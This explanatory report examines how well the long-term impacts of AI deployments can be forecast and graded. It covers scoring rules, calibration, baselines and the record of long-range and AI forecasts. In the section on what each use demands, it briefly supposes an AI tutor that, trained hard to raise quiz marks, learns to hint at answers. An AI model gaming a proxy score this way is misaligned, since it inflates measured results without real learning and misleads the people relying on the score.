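# How reliably the long-term societal impacts of AI deployments can be predicted and scored

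## What a long-term impact estimate claims and how its accuracy is measured

A long-term impact estimate is a claim about how much deploying an AI system changes some outcome years or decades later, compared with not deploying it. AI developers could use such estimates to train systems toward behaviour that does lasting good. Regulators, hospitals and school boards want them when deciding whether to allow a system to be used, and courts may need them to decide whether a company owes compensation for harm. The estimates are hard to make because the system's effects reach people through schools, employers and markets, and are mixed with the effects of everything else that happens in the meantime. They are also hard to check because the outcome can't be observed until long after the estimate was needed.

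Suppose that in September 2027 a school district gives an AI mathematics tutor to all its twelve-year-olds, and the seller predicts that it will raise their average earnings at age thirty-two by 2%. If they would otherwise earn an average of $60,000 a year at that age, the predicted gain is $1,200 a year per person. Nobody can check this prediction before 2047. The time between making a forecast and being able to check it is the forecast's horizon, which here is twenty years.

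### State forecasts and impact forecasts

A prediction that the district's former pupils will earn $61,200 on average in 2047 is a state forecast, because it describes the world at a certain date regardless of what made it that way. A prediction that the tutor will add $1,200 to what they would have earned anyway is an impact forecast. The economist David Rhys Bernard makes this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, and points out that most research on forecasting concerns states.

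A forecaster who predicts states well may not predict impacts well. Predicting 2047 earnings to within 5% would be very good for a twenty-year forecast, but a 5% error is about $3,000, two and a half times the effect the company claims. Conversely, a forecaster who fails to foresee a recession can still be right about the tutor's effect, as long as the recession lowers earnings about equally with and without the tutor.

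In symbols, the impact is

Y(deployed) − Y(not deployed)

where Y is the outcome, in this case earnings at thirty-two. Only one of the two quantities ever comes to pass. The other is the counterfactual, what would have happened had the district not bought the tutor. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and one of his examples comes close to the tutor. A fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then sits a test. Whichever programme the child takes, the score under the other one is lost for good.

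Holland describes two ways round the problem. The first is to observe the same thing under both conditions and assume that nothing else has changed, as when a person flicks a light switch on and off. Children can't be returned to their earlier state in this way, so the practical method is to estimate an average effect instead of each child's. Some pupils get the tutor and others do not, and the gap between the two groups' mean earnings estimates the mean of Y(deployed) minus the mean of Y(not deployed). Researchers call this average difference the treatment effect and often express it in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome to compare effects on different outcomes. If earnings at thirty-two have an SD of $40,000, the company's $1,200 is 0.03 SD, which is small. The comparison is most trustworthy in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the tutor, so the groups differ at the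 start only by luck.

The hypothetical district gave the tutor to everyone, so it has no untreated group and would have to compare its pupils with earlier year groups or neighbouring districts, which differ in other ways. Even a trial rests on assumptions, including that tutoring some pupils doesn't affect the others. If tutored pupils get jobs that other local pupils would otherwise have got, the gap between the groups will be larger than the gain to the district as a whole.

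### What an estimate has to fix in advance

Many old forecasts are useless as evidence because of how their makers phrased them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 at the latest is not, because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast is. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave a figure for the number of Americans aged fourteen and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers later found disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only from age fifteen.

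For an impact estimate, at least five things need settling before anyone can grade it.

| Part | Too loose to check | Checkable version for the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Pupils will do better in life" | Annual pre-tax earnings in tax records, in 2027 dollars |
| Population | "Our pupils" | Everyone in the district's seventh grade in September 2027, including those who later move away |
| Date | "In the long run" | Calendar year 2047 |
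| Comparison | "Thanks to the tutor" | The same lessons with the district's existing software |
| Range of uncertainty | "Around 2%" | 2%, with a 90% chance that the effect lies between −1% and 5% |

The comparison is the most difficult part because it describes a world that does not exist. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a patient who developed diabetes after taking 80mg of a drug daily for three years. Whether the drug caused her diabetes may depend on whether the alternative is a 40mg dose, two years of treatment, or no drug at all. The paper also discusses lawsuits in which American states claimed the health costs of smoking from tobacco companies that had kept quiet about the dangers. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, people would have lived longer, and the health services might have spent more in total. The claim makes sense only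 if one imagines people living exactly as long as they did but in better health, and Dawid and Musio call that sort of choice "a matter of imagination rather than science".

The same difficulty applies to the tutor, in a milder form. Many pupils without the district's tutor would use a general-purpose AI model at home. The tutor might well add 2% to earnings compared with no AI at all, but it might add almost nothing compared with what the pupils would have used instead.

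### The Brier score

Suppose the company also says that there is a 70% probability that the effect on earnings will be positive. The usual grade for a statement like this is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the effect turns out positive, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and evaluators average over many forecasts. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula of 1950 gives figures twice as large, which explains why some published scores look oddly high.)

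Squaring the gap looks like a technicality, but it gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Let a forecaster believe that the probability is q and report p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.42, but by reporting 100% they would expect 0.30, and lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief.

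Most impact estimates are amounts with a range around them, but the Brier score handles only yes-or-no events. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to amounts. It applies the Brier score to the forecast's implied probability that the effect is below each possible threshold (1%, 2%, and so on), then adds up the results. For forecasts that consist only of a range, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends an interval score. This score penalises wide ranges as well as ranges that miss the outcome, so a forecaster gains nothing by predicting an effect between −50% and 50%.

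Requiring a proper scoring rule still leaves a choice of rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of measure also affects comparisons in practice. When Bernard asked people to forecast the results of randomised trials, experienced forecasters beat academics on a logarithmic score, which uses the whole range a person gives. He reports on Manifund that the two groups did not differ significantly in the error of their central guesses alone.

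### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

An average score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

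A forecaster can be good at calibration or discrimination without being good at both. If five of ten tutoring products raise earnings, a forecaster who gives each product a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A second forecaster who gives 20% to each of the five that work and 5% to each of the five that fail separates the two groups perfectly but gets a worse score, 0.32, because the probabilities are far too low.

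Recent AI models have a problem similar to the rival's. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested them on scientific hypotheses, half of which the evidence supported. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one about 74% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than those from always stating the base rate, the overall share of hypotheses that were supported. A standard statistical correction that remaps the stated probabilities improves calibration without changing the ranking. Miscalibration is therefore easier to fix than poor ranking, provided there are enough settled cases to work out the correction, but twenty-year forecasts offer few. Calibration can't be measured from a single forecast,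 and the company's 70% forecast will have produced only one outcome by 2047.

Any of these grades means little without a baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser points out that forecasters can look impressive by picking easy questions, such as whether the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To correct for this, their forecasts can be compared with a simple baseline on the same questions, which might predict no change, extend the past trend in a straight line, or state the base rate. For the level of earnings in 2047, the obvious baseline is the trend. For the tutor's impact, "no change" means an effect of zero, which will be hard to beat if most educational products do little. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on prediction-market questions, includes a base-rate forecast beside each group of results for this reason.

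Meteorologists turn the comparison into a skill score, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the forecaster's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. A Brier score of 0.20 against a baseline of 0.25 gives a skill score of 0.2. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying rule is, though with the Brier score, forecasters gain less from gaming them as the number of forecasts grows. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, also uses a rescaled measure. Epoch AI describes it as an index from 0 to 100%, adjusted for question difficulty, on which an uninformed guess gets 50%.

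### Good scores on rare events

Baselines matter most when the event is rare, as meteorologists learned in 1884. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% of them were correct. The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, treats the dispute that followed as the start of serious work on how to grade forecasts.

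Finley did have some skill. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, he caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. If he had issued those 100 alarms at random, he would have caught about two. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reveal this skill, and it gives undeserved credit to a forecaster who always says no.

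The Brier score can also make a forecaster with no knowledge of particular cases look good when events are rare. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% can expect a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50% on even bets. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through a test with fifty questions of this rare kind and fifty even bets. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even bets averages 0.125, while one who knows only the base rates averages about 0.149. Cutting the score on the even bets from 0.25 to about 0.20 would improve the average by the same amount as perfect foresight about the rare events. Since the gravest harms people fear from AI are rare or have never happened, an average score is a poor guide to whether a forecaster can predict them.

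### Grading a forecast and grading a deployment

"Scoring" an impact can also mean grading the deployment on its effects, rather than the forecast on its accuracy. If an analyst correctly predicted that the tutor would lower earnings by 3%, the forecast would get an excellent grade even though the tutor would get a terrible one.

Scoring rules determine how to grade the forecast, but not how to grade the tutor, which depends on what people value. An average gain of $1,200 might go entirely to pupils who were already ahead, or come with more anxiety and fewer friendships, so somebody has to decide how much each of these counts. The resulting number becomes a proxy score once an organisation rewards or optimises it instead of the outcomes themselves.

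A grade given to the tutor in 2027 is also a forecast, and it can be wrong in all the ways a forecast can. Researchers shorten the wait with surrogates, which are early measurements, such as test results, that stand in for a later outcome. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compares estimates of this kind with the results of long trials. Researchers also have methods for grading forecasts before the outcome is known.

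### What each use demands

How accurate an estimate has to be depends on its use. In training, an AI system produces many candidate behaviours, and the process strengthens those with higher scores, so only the order of the scores matters. If the predicted benefit of every answer an AI tutor gives is 10% too high, training goes the same way as before. Discrimination (ranking behaviours correctly) therefore matters much more than calibration (predicting the right size of benefit). The ranking must also stay correct as the system is optimised for higher scores, which is harder to achieve. Weekly quiz marks may rank ordinary teaching styles correctly, because pupils who learn more do better on quizzes. But a tutor trained hard to raise quiz marks may learn to hint at the answers, which raises marks without improving learning.

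A school board deciding on deployment can use much rougher estimates, because it needs only the sign and approximate size of the effect. If the tutor costs $2,000 per pupil in total and raises earnings for a whole career, the board should buy it whether the gain is 1% or 3%. Confounding could mislead the board, however. A decision requires one forecast with the treatment and one without, and Dawid and Musio warn that people who want a treatment may differ from those who do not, even before they receive it. For example, districts that buy AI tutors early may have richer parents. A board can often make an early mistake less harmful by starting with a few schools and changing its mind if the results are poor, though the pupils in those schools cannot regain a wasted year.

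Liability requires proof that a particular defendant caused a particular person's harm, and neither a good ranking nor a good average provides that proof. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) observes that most scientific work studies the effects of causes, such as what a drug does to the people who take it, while the law is mostly concerned with what caused an effect that one person has already suffered. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports that the statute in Queensland, Australia, requires the defendant's breach of duty to have been a necessary condition of the harm.

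Dawid and Musio describe a case that shows how different the two questions are. More than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court found that they had not proven Lipitor can cause diabetes at doses of 10, 20 and 40mg, and left the question open for 80mg. In the two test cases, it held that the women could not establish that Lipitor had caused their diabetes, and Pfizer won.

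Suppose a large randomised trial finds that 12% of pupils with the AI tutor fail their final mathematics exam, against 10% of pupils without it. For a school board, that is strong evidence against the tutor. But a former pupil who failed and sues the company has a weaker case than the trial might suggest. On the simplest reading, ten of every twelve tutored pupils who failed would have failed anyway, and the court cannot tell from the trial whether this pupil was one of the ten.

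## How accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead have been

People have published forecasts for decades ahead since at least the 1960s, and the target dates of many have now passed. In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed this record for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could trust its own long-range forecasts. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, then commissioned a new study, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

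Part of the trouble was vague wording, as in the 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts. Just as important, most of the old forecasters stated no confidence at all or used words like "likely", which people use for a wide range of probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores or calibration. There was also seldom even a simple baseline, such as a record of how ordinary educated people at the time would have answered the same questions.

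Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. Many exercises had no plan for checking the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous ones ever went back to check. A low hit rate in such an exercise could therefore come from the difficulty of the task or from a lack of effort. The closest he found to an exception was the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded political questions but had not yet published results for his 25-year forecasts when Muehlhauser wrote.

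### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, grades forecasts that thirteen people made in 1988 and thirty-four people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of twenty-one candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged forty possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a new boundary between Russia and Ukraine. Fifteen forecasters had spent a large part of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread, and nine had written about border disputes or secession. The researchers treated these people as experts on their own topic and compared them with the other forecasters, who were highly educated generalists.

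The researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. They left out cases like Iceland, which nobody expected to build nuclear weapons, and questions like who would be US president in 25 years, which they thought nobody could answer. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as yes. The nuclear figure reflects weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

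The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score from always giving the share that changed as the probability. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline is hard to beat.

| Topic | Horizon | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
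| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the gap came from discrimination. At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. Border experts did no better than non-experts, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. These experts gave an average probability of only 37% to the borders that did change within 25 years.

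Forecasts of both nuclear status and borders became less accurate with time, but error grew 2.5 times faster on borders. The higher rate of border changes doesn't explain the difference, because the base-rate score worsens by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on either topic. Over the same period, the forecasters' scores worsened by about 0.04 on nuclear status and 0.09 on borders. In skill scores calculated from the rounded figures, the proliferation experts scored about 0.5 at 25 years, halfway between the baseline and perfect foresight. The border forecasters scored about 0.33 at five years but only 0.12 at 25, when they were only slightly more accurate than someone who knew how many borders would change but not which.

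Many forecasters also misjudged how risk builds up. If an event has a steady 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most people whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it by less than this formula requires, and the proliferation experts came closest to following it. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, which may not be true in real countries. Still, the mistake matters for anyone who uses a small yearly risk to estimate the risk over decades.

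The evidence for the proliferation experts' success is weak. All the positive outcomes came from three countries, two of which tested weapons in the same year. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate questions, so a person who foresaw Pakistan's tests got credit for them several times. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points, so somebody who saw a 3% risk had to enter either zero or 10%. Of all answers, 65% were zero.

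The experts' good record also depended on nuclear weapons not being used. In 1997 they put the chance that someone would use one in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-experts put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when no one did. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts on these questions, with 0.85 against 0.73.

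### Economic ranges that are calibrated but wide

Economic data allow a much larger test, because researchers can give a forecasting formula only the data up to 1918, for example, and compare its forecast with what came next. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six formulas this way on ten variables, including growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates. It used about 150 years of data from up to eighteen countries. Each formula produced a range that was meant to contain the variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68% of the time.

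Some variables, such as economic growth, tend to return to a normal level. One of the best formulas for these was a simple one that predicts each year will resemble the year before, with a pull back towards the long-run average. In the median case, its ranges contained the true average 70% of the time at ten years and 66% at 25, close to the intended 68%, but only 54% at 50. Other variables, such as interest rates, drift without any clear normal level. The best formula for these predicts that the latest value will persist, and its median figures were 70% at ten years and 72% at 25. Results varied widely around these medians. In a quarter of the tests on drifting variables at 25 years, the ranges contained the true average 39% of the time or less.

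Lunsford and West conclude that forecasters can produce reasonably well-calibrated ranges up to 25 years ahead, but that none of the six formulas was well calibrated at 50 years. Even their long histories allow few independent tests, because the formulas require the first 48 years of data to get started, leaving at most four separate 25-year periods and two 50-year periods in each country.

Good calibration often came from wider ranges. For the drifting variables at 25 years, the latest-value formula typically gave ranges more than six times as wide as those from a formula that treats each year as an independent draw around the historical average. The extra width was needed, since the narrow ranges contained the true average only 9% of the time. The gain was less clear for the variables that return to a normal level, where the narow ranges contained the true average 42% of the time, compared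 with 66% for the better-calibrated formula, but the two had almost the same interval score, which penalises both width and misses.

A well-calibrated range can still be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose thirty-two-year-olds in the school district with the AI tutor earn $45,000 on average in 2027, and a well-calibrated forecast puts real earnings growth over the next twenty years between 0.5% and 2% a year. Thirty-two-year-olds would then earn between about $50,000 and $67,000 on average in 2047. That range might be good enough for planning a pension scheme, but it is about fourteen times as wide as the $1,200 gain the seller predicts.

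A range for the tutor's effect can have the same fault. If an analyst tells the school board that the tutor will change earnings by between −6% and +10%, the analyst may be perfectly calibrated, but the board still won't know whether to buy the tutor. A range settles a decision only if nearly all the values in it would lead to the same choice.

### Graded forecasts of technology

Some collections of technology forecasts have scored well, despite the reputation of such forecasts for being wildly wrong. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76.

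That figure depends heavily on the grading rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if any developed country had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or was using one, even as an experiment. The success rate is 73% if half-true forecasts count as wrong and 81% if they count as right. They also report a figure of 89%, which counts a forecast as correct if the technology has made significant progress and is still an active area of research. They removed the vaguest forecasts before grading, but they also turned statements that something was possible if research went well into flat predictions that it would exist, which may have made some forecasters look less accurate than they were.

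The study has no baseline for how well an ordinary well-informed person would have done with the same list. The researchers also didn't count important new technologies that nobody had forecast. They consider this the more serious limitation because a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from a wrong prediction.

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found that only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead were successful. Much of the gap between this figure and Kott and Perconti's 76% could come from how the two studies treated timing. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. If a 1996 forecast said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, Fye's rule required the weapon to appear between about 2013 and 2027, while Kott and Perconti's rule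 accepted any date up to 2020. A weapon that arrived in 1998 would therefore count as a success only under Kott and Perconti's rule.

Accuracy also varied by type of technology. Forecasts about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while forecasts about guns, vehicles, armour and other physical systems averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from Albright (2002), who looked at a set of 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright argues that forecasters could extend a trend in computing, where costs were already falling and capability rising steadily in 1967.

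Predictions by individual futurists are harder to grade because they are often less precise. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the research group Arb to find and score predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions made at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

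Karnofsky considers this a respectable record, mainly because many of Asimov's correct predictions were far from obvious at the time, though he acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good one. The graders rated how difficult each prediction was, but those ratings are subjective, and Karnofsky disagreed with at least one. A hit rate can also overstate the skill of someone who makes many predictions. Heinlein, for example, wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

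Almost all of these forecasts concern whether a technology would exist. Kott and Perconti tested for technical readiness partly because they found it easier and more objective to judge than adoption or impact. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short online post, gives one reader's impression of many old predictions rather than a count. It reports that futurists were far better at saying what would become technically possible than at saying when, and that they showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences. Those consequences matter most here, because a forecaster estimating the impact of an AI tutor already knows that the product works and has to predict what people will do with it.

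Kott and Perconti mention one small study of a social institution. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions (72%) were right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is mildly encouraging, though random guessing is a weak baseline.

### Whether long-range forecasting is possible

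Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps, Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. The Skeptics hold that long-range forecasting of social affairs is futile because small events can change the course of history, and nobody can measure the world finely enough to see those events coming. The Meliorists expect some topics to be predictable and others not, depending on the period and the forecasters' skill.

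Sceptics can find considerable support in this record. Researchers who looked for predictable questions found that expertise helped on only one of their two topics, and that result depends on three countries. If a nuclear war had broken out, the best forecasters would have looked like the worst. The economic forecast ranges are reliable mainly because they are wide, and the high scores for technology forecasts come from studies without baselines. A sceptic could also argue that much of what forecasters get right at 25 years is that most things stay the same.

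That last argument doesn't explain the nuclear results. Predicting that no country would change its status would have earned a Brier score of 0.12 at 25 years, and the proliferation experts did better, scoring 0.05. They also had sensible reasons. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later. The experts still did better when the researchers left out the easy countries, and when they scored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb.

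Optimists would expect expertise to help more in forecasting nuclear proliferation than in forecasting border changes. Specialists understand well the materials and engineering needed to build a nuclear weapon, and they can often see whether a government has an active programme and a strong motive. No comparable body of knowledge exists about when a province will break away. The optimists can also point out that the forecasters worked quickly, with no training and no chance to discuss their answers. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, with the largest gains at 25 years, so a better-organised effort might improve it further.

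Sceptics and optimists disagree partly about what would count as evidence. Sceptics can dismiss any success as luck, and optimists can blame any failure on poor working conditions or the wrong choice of experts. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two camps design studies together and state beforehand what results they expect and how far each result would change their minds. For example, sceptics might bet that expertise has no effect beyond five years. If they were right, the effect of 0.4 standard deviations that Tetlock and colleagues found for proliferation experts would be very surprising.

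The evidence so far favors the moderate position. Experts in one field beat a demanding baseline over 25 years, so the claim that nobody can ever forecast that far ahead looks too strong. But their success gives no reason to trust experts on a new topic where nobody has checked their accuracy, since the border specialists did not have the same success despite similar credentials.

### What has been predictable, and how AI's effects compare

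Totals are easiest to forecast when they change slowly because most of what will make them up already exists. Muehlhauser lists a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. It reached about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was only about 4% too high. But the increase was about 2 billion instead of the predicted 2.25 billion, an error of about 12%. Impact estimates are always about a change, and a forecast of a total can look excellent even when the forecast of the change is only fairly good.

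Forecasters have done fairly well with technologies that were already improving steadily, and with long-run averages of economic variables when wide ranges were acceptable. They have done much worse at predicting the timing of new technologies and political break-ups, where the outcome depends on how many parties react to one another. Long-term social consequences seem similarly hard to predict, although few people have graded forecasts of them.

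Some of what matters for an AI deployment is predictable. The school district can estimate quite well how many of its twelve-year-olds in 2027 will be alive and of working age in 2047, and the educational make-up of a workforce changes slowly because most workers stay in it for decades. These facts help an analyst describe the conditions in which the tutor will have its effect, and they limit how fast some effects can spread.

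The effect itself looks more like the border questions. It depends on how teachers use the tutor, whether neighbouring districts buy something similar, and what employers still pay people to do once AI can do much of the work. The product will also keep changing, so the tutor that pupils use in 2030 may have little in common with the one the district bought. Lunsford and West could test their formulas on 150 years of data, but general-purpose AI models have been in wide use for only a few years, so nobody can yet check a forecast range for their social effects against even one completed ten-year period.

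Every forecast in this record predicts whether something would happen. Proliferation experts did well when asked whether Pakistan would test a nuclear weapon, but nobody asked them how much sanctions had reduced the chance of a test, which is the kind of question one has to answer to estimate impact.

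## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

Forecasts about AI can target what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or what that use does to society. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next, though people often conflate them. An AI tutor might solve every problem in the seventh-grade textbook while most pupils ignore it, or every pupil might use it daily and earn no more as an adult. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction and argue that much apparent disagreement about the future of AI comes from people forecasting different targets.

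Researchers have graded several sets of forecasts about AI test scores, a few forecasts of revenue, and almost none about jobs, health or politics.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

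| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' four probabilities give a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' give 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong.

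Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the resolved questions, although the experts did better on AI. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

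Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

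### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year ahead were closer. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about where AI would stand at the end of the year, and Epoch AI later reviewed the results. The first five rows below are benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
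| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

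Most of the benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the clearest miss. The forecasters had some help because, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already scored 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after that announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

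Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure that was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started from there and expected revenue to triple, as the more optimistic respondents did, would have predicted only $19.2 billion. In contrast, the forecasters overestimated the rise in public concern, expecting roughly seven to nine times the actual increase.

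The two errors were in opposite directions, so no general correction, such as raising every forecast, would have fixed both. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That optimism may partly explain their success with benchmarks in a year of fast progress, though they still underestimated revenue.

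Revenue and public opinion are also only indirect measures of the effects that an impact estimate describes. A school district's payments for an AI tutor show demand for the product, but they would be the same if the pupils learned nothing.

### Choosing whom to trust about 2050 or 2100

The tournament participants' accuracy on near-term questions gives little basis for choosing between their conflicting views of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then compared the groups' views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

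The forecasters with the best records were, on average, no more or less worried about the risk from AI this century than the others. A government that listened only to them would therefore end up with about the same estimate of the risk, and the disagreement among forecasters would remain unresolved.

The survey of forecasts for 2025 produced a similar result. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. The benchmark results are therefore not evidence for 2030 over later dates, although the AI Futures Project remarks that good benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that the survey's median date of 2030 is on track.

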